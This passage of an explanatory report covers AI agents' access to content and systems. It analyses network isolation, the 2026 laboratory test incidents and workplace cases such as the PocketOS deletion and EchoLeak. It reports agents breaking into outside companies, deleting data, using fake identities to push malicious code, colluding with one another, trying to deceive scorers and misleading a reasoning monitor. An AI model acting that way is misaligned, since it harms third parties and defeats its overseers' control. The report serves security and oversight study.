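Publishers fear that agents will take their articles without sending them readers. *terms.txt* cites a Pew study that followed 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Fewer readers would mean less income for a publisher like Ziff Davis, which earns much of its money from advertising and from purchases through its links.

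This argument is weaker for a subscriber, who has already paid. If she may ask a human assistant to summarize an article, it is hard to see why she may not ask a software one. Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in the user's address at a checkout. It also accused Amazon, which sells its own agents, of suppressing a competitor that bypasses Amazon's advertising. A site that can exclude every agent but its own can limit its customers' choice for reasons unrelated to security.

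But an agent may also send the subscriber's article to a company that has no subscription. Comet, for example, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers. If the company stores articles and reuses them for other customers, one subscription could serve thousands of people. Chen, Canini and colleagues found such sharing for public pages. When they tested personalized links, they found no leak from one user to another, so their study gives no evidence that it happens with private pages.

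The best compromise is probably to let the agent read what the subscriber may read, without giving its developer any further rights to the text. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that links an agent to its user's existing subscription without revealing who the user is. The newspaper could then recognize the agent and apply separate rules to it. Until such tokens are common, the newspaper can limit how many articles each account may open a day. An agent copying the archive would hit that limit whatever name it gave, while one summarizing the morning's news would not. The newspaper would still need a contract to restrict storage and reuse, because its server can't control the text after sending it.

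## Network isolation and the test incidents of 2026

An agent's operator uses network isolation to limit which machines the agent can contact, whereas a paywall restricts every visitor's access to one website. Between July and September 2026, several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems in ways nobody intended. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests.

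### How a network boundary works

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Permits or blocks connections between machines | It can't control what a permitted machine does next |
| List of permitted destinations | Blocks every destination that isn't on the list | A listed site may publish what the agent sends or pass requests on |
| Proxy | Makes requests on the agent's behalf, so it can inspect, log or refuse them | The proxy has its own connection to the outside |
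| Sandbox | Confines the agent's code to a separate environment with limited access to files and networks | A flaw in the sandbox, or in anything connected to it, can let the code out |

Operators usually combine these controls. A sandbox might block all outgoing connections except those to a proxy, which allows traffic only to approved destinations. Blocking everything and then adding exceptions, known as default deny, is safer than listing forbidden sites, because nobody can list every site an agent shouldn't visit.

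The exceptions to a network block need as much care as the block itself. Suppose the personnel department's agent sometimes has to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers publish on the internet. The operator doesn't want to give the agent internet access, so she sets up an internal service that downloads packages for it, and the firewall lets the agent contact only that service and the leave database. The agent has no direct connection to the internet, but it can still reach the internet if it can get the package service to fetch something other than a package. The service is then another confused deputy, and the firewall doesn't stop it because a permitted program is making a permitted connection.

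Let $D(x)$ be the set of machines that the firewall lets machine $x$ contact, and let $D$ of a set be everything its members can contact. An administrator who checks the agent's own rule sees only $D(\text{agent})$. In the worst case, the agent can reach

$$D^*(\text{agent}) = D(\text{agent}) \cup D(D(\text{agent})) \cup D(D(D(\text{agent}))) \cup \dots$$

For the personnel agent, $D$ contains two machines and $D^*$ contains the whole internet. A well-built package service refuses to forward arbitrary requests, so the agent can usually reach much less than $D^*$, but only if the service has no flaw the agent can exploit. The service therefore needs as much protection as the firewall. The safest remedy is to take the service offline as well and have staff load approved packages in advance, though the agent then can't install packages the staff didn't anticipate.

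### Routes left open by mistake

Developers test how well a model can hack before they release it. In a common exercise called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a piece of secret text. For these tests, developers usually switch off the filters that their public products use to block hacking, because they want to measure everything the model can do.

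Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found that models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations in a total of six runs.

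The most serious case involved four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the agents attacked the real one. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later found that in the most aggressive run, the agent also downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account.

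Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to enter the company's live database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its intended target and broke into an unrelated company's systems.

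In August, while assembling records for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a January incident that its earlier search had missed. In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

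*Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during an exercise run by Irregular. Again, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes an incident in which a misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular, which also ran that test, said the model had not escaped a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

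Much of the list stems from the arrangements of a single supplier, Irregular, so the incidents are not separate discoveries of the same weakness. Irregular told Sabin that Google's incident involved the same security issues as those at other laboratories. A person familiar with the matter said that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A default-deny rule, tested before each exercise, would probably have prevented all of these incidents without any change to the models.

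### A route left open on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, so that they could download tools. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models, with the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a person being alert.

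A list of permitted destinations would have helped, but one that only allowed or blocked whole sites might not have been enough. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and discuss changes to it. An agent may have good reason to download a tool from GitHub, but a list that permits this also lets the agent post there. To allow downloads and block posts, the operator needs a proxy that can distinguish reading from writing.

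### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could use an internal package service that had internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

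OpenAI had several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

1. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
2. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but decided that the test did not have to stop.
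3. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they knew about.
4. On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

All the agents had shared one login to the package service, which OpenAI withdrew from new work after the July outage. Blocking one flaw did not change the design, in which a service that agents could attack was connected to the internet.

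Once online, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already publicly exposed. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on 41 of its production servers between July 11 and 13, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers download.

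The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had reached cloud credentials. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Isolation therefore failed between the agents and the internet and also among the agents, and the same package service was responsible for both failures.

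### Agents on government websites

In September, OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer that involved US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching these sites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online.

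The SEC said that nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, alleged that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Network isolation could not have prevented the access, because an agent that searches government websites must be able to connect to them. The keys are an example of found credentials. Keeping credentials out of public view and limiting what they give access to protects against this kind of failure. A proxy that blocked posting could have stopped the agents from republishing the SEC's information.

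### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | First known access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | January | Anthropic searched old records in July and August |
| Google's tests | May | Irregular says the laboratories heard in late July |
| AISI's test | July 25 | AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 |

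Victims did not reliably detect the incidents. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face did better, using a language model to sort security alerts and then to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Filters on commercial models blocked this analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

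AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI was not monitoring the test itself. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

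Monitors of this kind can repeat an agent's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one on the record of the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent, Mythos 5, kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A firewall log avoids this problem because it records a connection even if the agent treats it as simulated.

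### What agents did when a target looked real

The models responded differently to signs that they had left the exercise. Anthropic investigated this by restarting them from points in the original runs, sometimes with altered evidence.

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, and never checked whether it had permission to access the site. When Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Proof that the business was genuine barely changed this rate, but information about permission did. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

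Mythos 5 discounted evidence that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the results as real after only 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger hints made it more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real but did not significantly change its behavior. It dropped its original plan only when told outright that a machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of the replays where it was told this, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

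A reminder to stay within the task also became less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. An instruction given at the start of a task that runs for many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

The unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying a company as real, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which made the original stop look more like luck. According to Sabin, Gemini also stopped once it identified the companies as real, but Anthropic's result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a few such cases.

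Wijk and colleagues found that many agents at OpenAI knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they wanted to help their peers and thought the results would be useful. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, over 90% quickly took part. One hesitated to run unauthorized code, then went ahead when another agent sent "GO", which it took as authorization. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

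Some agents might have stopped if they had been able to. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times after losing its target, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. When Anthropic gave the research model an approved way to end a broken task, the model always used it within four steps of finding its target gone. Such an exit is easy to provide, but it helps only an agent that recognizes its task is broken.

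### Why the counts are not rates for ordinary use

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about one in 12. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and Anthropic's total includes runs in which the route to the internet may have been closed. Within AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol involved unsanctioned actions, while the 44 runs with other models had none. Even these runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used.

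The conditions were also far from normal. Testers had told the agents to break into something and had removed the usual filters. Some tasks were probably impossible. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In a number of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. These obstacles can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

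OpenAI estimates that the instructions and software in its public products can make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer on the same test. The figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it supports the view that customers' agents are less dangerous than the July events suggest. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

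The government-site incidents are harder to dismiss because the agents' work was much closer to what customers ask agents to do. Condon describes agents that were gathering information and had not been assigned to attack anything. The outcomes were much milder, and a handful of incidents doesn't show how often such searches go wrong. But the incidents are evidence that agents can go beyond their assigned task on the open web without being given a hacking task, as agents also did in controlled tests of office work.

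### The laboratories' explanations and their critics

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model's conduct. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but says proper isolation would still have prevented the incidents. Both parts of this explanation fit the replays. Open internet access made the attacks possible, and a more careful model would have used it less.

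Newer Anthropic models attack less often in simulations of these events, and Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The simulations can't show which explanation is right, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

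OpenAI names four problems in its models' behavior: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also admits that it had not extended its product safeguards to these tests. It describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. This difference affects the fix, because better protection for the answers would not have removed that motive. Many agents already had an answer but expected that the scorer might reject it. According to OpenAI, the scorer did not make the check they expected.

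Critics objected to how OpenAI handled the disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement a public-relations exercise first and an apology second. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing for details and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In its detailed August report, OpenAI supplied much of the information requested but could not rebut the objection that it had continued testing after seeing forbidden internet access in May.

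Some outside experts think alarm about the models is misplaced. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said much of the coverage had ignored the tests' offensive goals and reduced safeguards. His colleague Olivia Buzek asked whether developers should train models to complete any task they are given, when they could train them to refuse some. The incidents support both points, since the tests were artificial but involved real credentials, databases and people.

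### The repairs, and who has checked them

OpenAI has removed the package service from the research environment where the incident began. It is also limiting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations. High-risk agents are no longer allowed internet access, directly or through another service, apart from a tightly controlled store of web pages for specific tasks. Two independent layers now enforce their network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so a single flaw should not open both. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, and staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. After the government-site incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had added further safeguards.

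Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that stops an agent before it acts if it aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online. Anthropic also set new rules for outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

1. Keep the sandbox offline by default, with a connection only to the model, and store the model's access keys outside it.
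2. Verify this before every test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision first.
3. Confirm that the task is solvable.
4. State the boundaries as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment, which may be false.
5. Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The fourth rule has some experimental support. In AISI's later exercises, a more explicit ban on internet access nearly eliminated Astra's attacks on outside systems. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its hacking exercises, and will require testers to justify internet access each time. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier. Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials.

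Outsiders have examined the agents' behavior more closely than the repairs. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from what they published. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and advise on changes. CrowdStrike's expert scrutiny is useful, but the company was working for OpenAI.

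A METR review of Anthropic's safety claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower still. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not test any sandbox. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

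METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has better terms. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to records from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers would have the same access as employees for safety reviews. AISI also plans a METR review of its own incident. To check the repairs, an outside team would have to attack the rebuilt sandboxes, including every service connected to them, and publish what it found.

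## Incidents and surveys from workplaces

Most of the laboratory incidents of 2026 happened in hacking tests with the usual filters removed. Agents in workplaces have ordinary tasks, such as fixing code or summarizing mail, and some of these have also ended badly. The best-known cases cover all four ways of exceeding a remit, but only three involved a confirmed loss or theft:

| Case | Main failure | Known result |
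|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found credential | Real loss: an agent deleted a company's database, which its hosting company later restored |
| Coding assistant, reported November 2026 | Found credentials | Exposure of live passwords |
| EchoLeak, disclosed June 2025 | Injected text | Researchers' demonstration, with no known victims |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026 | Faulty barrier | Summaries of emails that company policy had put off limits |
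| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Faulty barrier | Researchers' demonstration that reached real internal data |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Too much access, used by outsiders | Real theft of data from hundreds of companies |
| Binance, October 2026 | Too much access, used by outsiders | Real theft of about $6.3 billion |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS in a staging environment, a practice copy of a company's systems. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

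PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one call to Railway deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it. The deleted volume contained live customer data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored.

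PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. It hadn't realized that Railway accepted the token for any operation, including deletion.

Some retellings name a different credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. Crane's account names Railway and describes a single call, which also removed the backups because they were on the same volume as the data. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have survived in Crane's version, but in Smith's it would have been safe only if the key didn't give access to it.

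The agent's reasons for deleting the database are less certain than the deletion itself. Crane's title also says the agent "confessed in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation of its own conduct may be wrong. Anthropic withdrew its first judgement of its test incidents for a similar reason.

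Railway said it had changed the deletion call to take effect after a delay, giving customers time to cancel. The delay limits the damage from a mistaken deletion, but an agent holding a token with unlimited rights could still read or change data. A token restricted to web addresses would have stopped this agent whatever it was trying to do.

### Passwords on a developer's computer

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, and exposed live passwords. Developers often store keys in these variables. The assistant had read whole configuration files in ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. TechRadar published the article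 with a tag naming a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so the vendor may be the source of the story.

The assistant needed one setting but read all of them, much as an agent with a service account can read 10,000 records to find one. Nobody has reported an outsider using the passwords. A company still has to replace passwords that appear in an agent's working text, because copies may remain in logs or with the model's developer. If a credential broker had held the passwords, the assistant could have read every setting without seeing a password.

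Smith also repeats a story from Archit Lohokare, chief executive of AppViewX, which sells software for managing machine credentials. Someone told an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key to a remote server, copied real production data, including personal information, and put it where the whole team could see it. Lohokare thinks agents that follow instructions literally with too much access are more common than agents that go "rogue". The story fits what researchers found in controlled tests, but Lohokare names neither the company nor the date, so outsiders can't check it.

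### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's email, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, the instructions could make it send the outsider information from the employee's other files, without the employee clicking on anything.

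Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers so customers didn't have to install anything, and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable to such an attack, but not that any company lost data this way.

Copilot had only the employee's own rights, which would have limited a theft to what that employee could read. A head of personnel, though, might be able to read every salary in the company. The flaw concerned where the data could be sent, which delegated access doesn't control. A system like Fides could have refused to send the data, provided it labeled the outsider's email as untrusted and checked every route by which data could leave.

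### Confidential emails in Copilot

Another fault in Copilot involved no attacker. Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot's chat was summarizing labeled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began rolling out a fix in early February. It didn't say how many customers the error affected.

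Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, which is plausible because Copilot was working in the user's own mailbox. But a company that sets such a policy wants the agent to have fewer rights than the user. In the formula $U \cap A \cap S$, the company's limit on the agent, $A$, failed, although the limits on the user's own rights, $U$, were enforced. The summary also creates a new copy of the confidential text, which the user may paste into a document without noticing where it came from.

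The customer could have found this fault by labeling a harmless test email in each folder and asking Copilot about those emails. Reviewing permissions would not have revealed it, because the customer's settings were correct. The test has to be repeated, since the vendor can change the software at any time.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems after running for less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, explains that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. They did what Cathedral wanted but went beyond what Anthropic, the data's owner, allowed.

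Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data the agents reached. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited internal information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about what the episode means and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also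 said Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Both accounts can be largely true. Salaries and private messages are restricted data by any ordinary standard, even if they are much less valuable to a rival than model weights. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the result is seen, since Cathedral benefits if it looks dramatic and Anthropic if it looks minor. "Under 12 hours" is hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled human team would have needed.

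Anthropic couldn't repair other companies' software, but customers can limit what each outside product can read. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Post that connecting outside applications to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. It had OAuth tokens for those companies' Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, so that it could record sales leads. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens from Drift's owner, Salesloft, and used them for about ten days to export data. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organizations.

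Salesforce received valid tokens from an approved application and returned the records, so the attackers didn't have to deceive the chat agent or the victims' employees. Tokens tied to a private key would have stopped the attackers, unless they had stolen the key too.

Besides sales records, the attackers took the text of support requests and searched it for passwords and keys that customers had included. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. A chat agent that records new leads probably has little need to read years of support requests, so giving it narrower access would have reduced the damage.

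Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, and Salesloft later took Drift offline while it rebuilt the product's security. Revoking the tokens could not recover the stolen data, but it ended the attackers' access to all customers' accounts at once, which would not have been possible if customers had pasted passwords into Drift instead.

### Binance's internal AI tool

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. The company's own report, as summarized by Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes these events:

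1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team.
2. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded another engineer to open a malicious "assignment" on his work computer.
3. On October 20, they used that computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took over the computers of two wallet engineers.
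4. One of these computers held a token that allowed its holder to start programs on Binance's servers.
5. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a program that made the wallets send out money.

The first transfers in the Binance hack took four minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses.

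In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the attack was the victim's AI, not any AI the attackers may have had. He describes the other steps, including the overly broad permission to start programs, as classic methods that needed no model. Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how companies understand the attack. But he plays down AI-powered attackers, a popular selling point in his industry.

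Segal also called this the first large incident on public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. The Drift theft came earlier and had more victims, but those attackers used only the product's tokens, whereas the Binance attackers used the AI tool itself.

It is harder to say how much the tool mattered, because Binance hasn't published what it was for or which rights it had. If any engineer could use it to run commands on colleagues' computers, it was a confused deputy with far too much access. If the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled already had those rights, the tool may only have saved the attackers time. The token in step 4 is a clearer fault, because a program that could reach the wallets should have needed more than one engineer's credential.

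Binance says it has rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the tool's access controls, replaced the affected computers and canceled the engineers' tokens. It hasn't described the new controls.

### What scans of agents count

Individual cases can't tell a company how common excessive access is. Security vendors try to measure this by scanning their customers' systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, summarizes one such report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks:

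| What Arrakis counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Enabled agents that had not run for 60 days | 76% |
| Enabled agents that had not run for 180 days | 44% |
| Dormant agents that an unsigned request from outside could start | About 25% |
| Agents with at least one trigger that doesn't properly check requests | 22.9% |
| Agents with keys or tokens that never expire, stored in their configuration | 19% |
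| Agents connected to at least one "sensitive" service | 70% |

At these rates, a company with 1,000 enabled agents would have about 760 dormant ones, of which about 190 could be started from outside. Each would run with its old credentials. According to Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. His explanation supports Microsoft's advice to give every agent a named owner.

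Some of the percentages are less alarming than they look. Under the 60-day definition, an agent that prepares a quarterly report would count as dormant for about a month of every quarter. The 180-day figure of 44% avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of neglect. Arrakis's list of sensitive services includes language model services and marketing platforms as well as cloud storage, so an agent can be in the 70% without being able to read anything confidential. Arrakis also reports that 99.4% of those agents had no verified protection against data loss on the sensitive connection, but some may have had protection that the scan didn't recognize.

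The sample consists of Arrakis's own customers. Companies that buy such a product may have more agents than average or be more careful with them, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The scan counted agents whose settings would have let an outsider start them, but it did not measure how many outsiders had actually started.

Other vendor figures cover more than agents. Smith's article repeats a claim that companies have 144 machine identities for every human one, up from 92 two years earlier. Machine identities can include ordinary service accounts and certificates, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Lohokare estimates that an agent often has 500 to 700 credentials but reports no sample.

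### Scans of MCP servers

Outsiders can check published MCP servers more easily than private agents because their code is often open. In 2025, researchers led by Mohammed Mehedi Hasan at Queen's University in Canada analyzed 1,899 open-source servers. They found that 7.2% had general security vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions.

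Vendors' scans that year gave much larger numbers. Astrix Security, which sells protection for machine credentials, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers. It reported that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In the scan that Prakash cites, none of about 2,000 servers had authentication.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Hasan's team looked for flaws in the code, but a server without such flaws can still take a fixed key from a settings file. Astrix looked at how servers get their credentials, and the scan in Prakash's paper looked at whether servers check who is calling them. A headline that describes any of these figures as the share of "insecure" servers hides the difference. The academic figure is the lowest partly because it has the narrowest definition.

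All three surveys counted servers without regard to how many people use them, so an abandoned hobby project that nobody runs counts as much as a server with a million users. The surveys can show how developers usually build MCP servers, but not how much restricted data the weak ones give access to. They also predate the current MCP authorization rules.

### What surveys of companies count

SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, commissioned a survey of 353 IT professionals in 2025. In the survey, 80% of respondents said their company's agents had taken unintended actions. 39% said agents had accessed systems or resources without authorization, and 23% said someone had tricked agents into revealing credentials.

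These percentages are shares of companies, so a company whose agents made one mistake in a million tasks counts the same as one whose agents made a mistake every day. The percentages would rise as companies use agents more, even if each agent became safer. Respondents may also disagree about what is unintended, and IT departments know only about events that somebody noticed. The survey is good evidence that many companies are familiar with such events, but its evidence about how often they happen is weak.

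### Why published incidents can't give a rate

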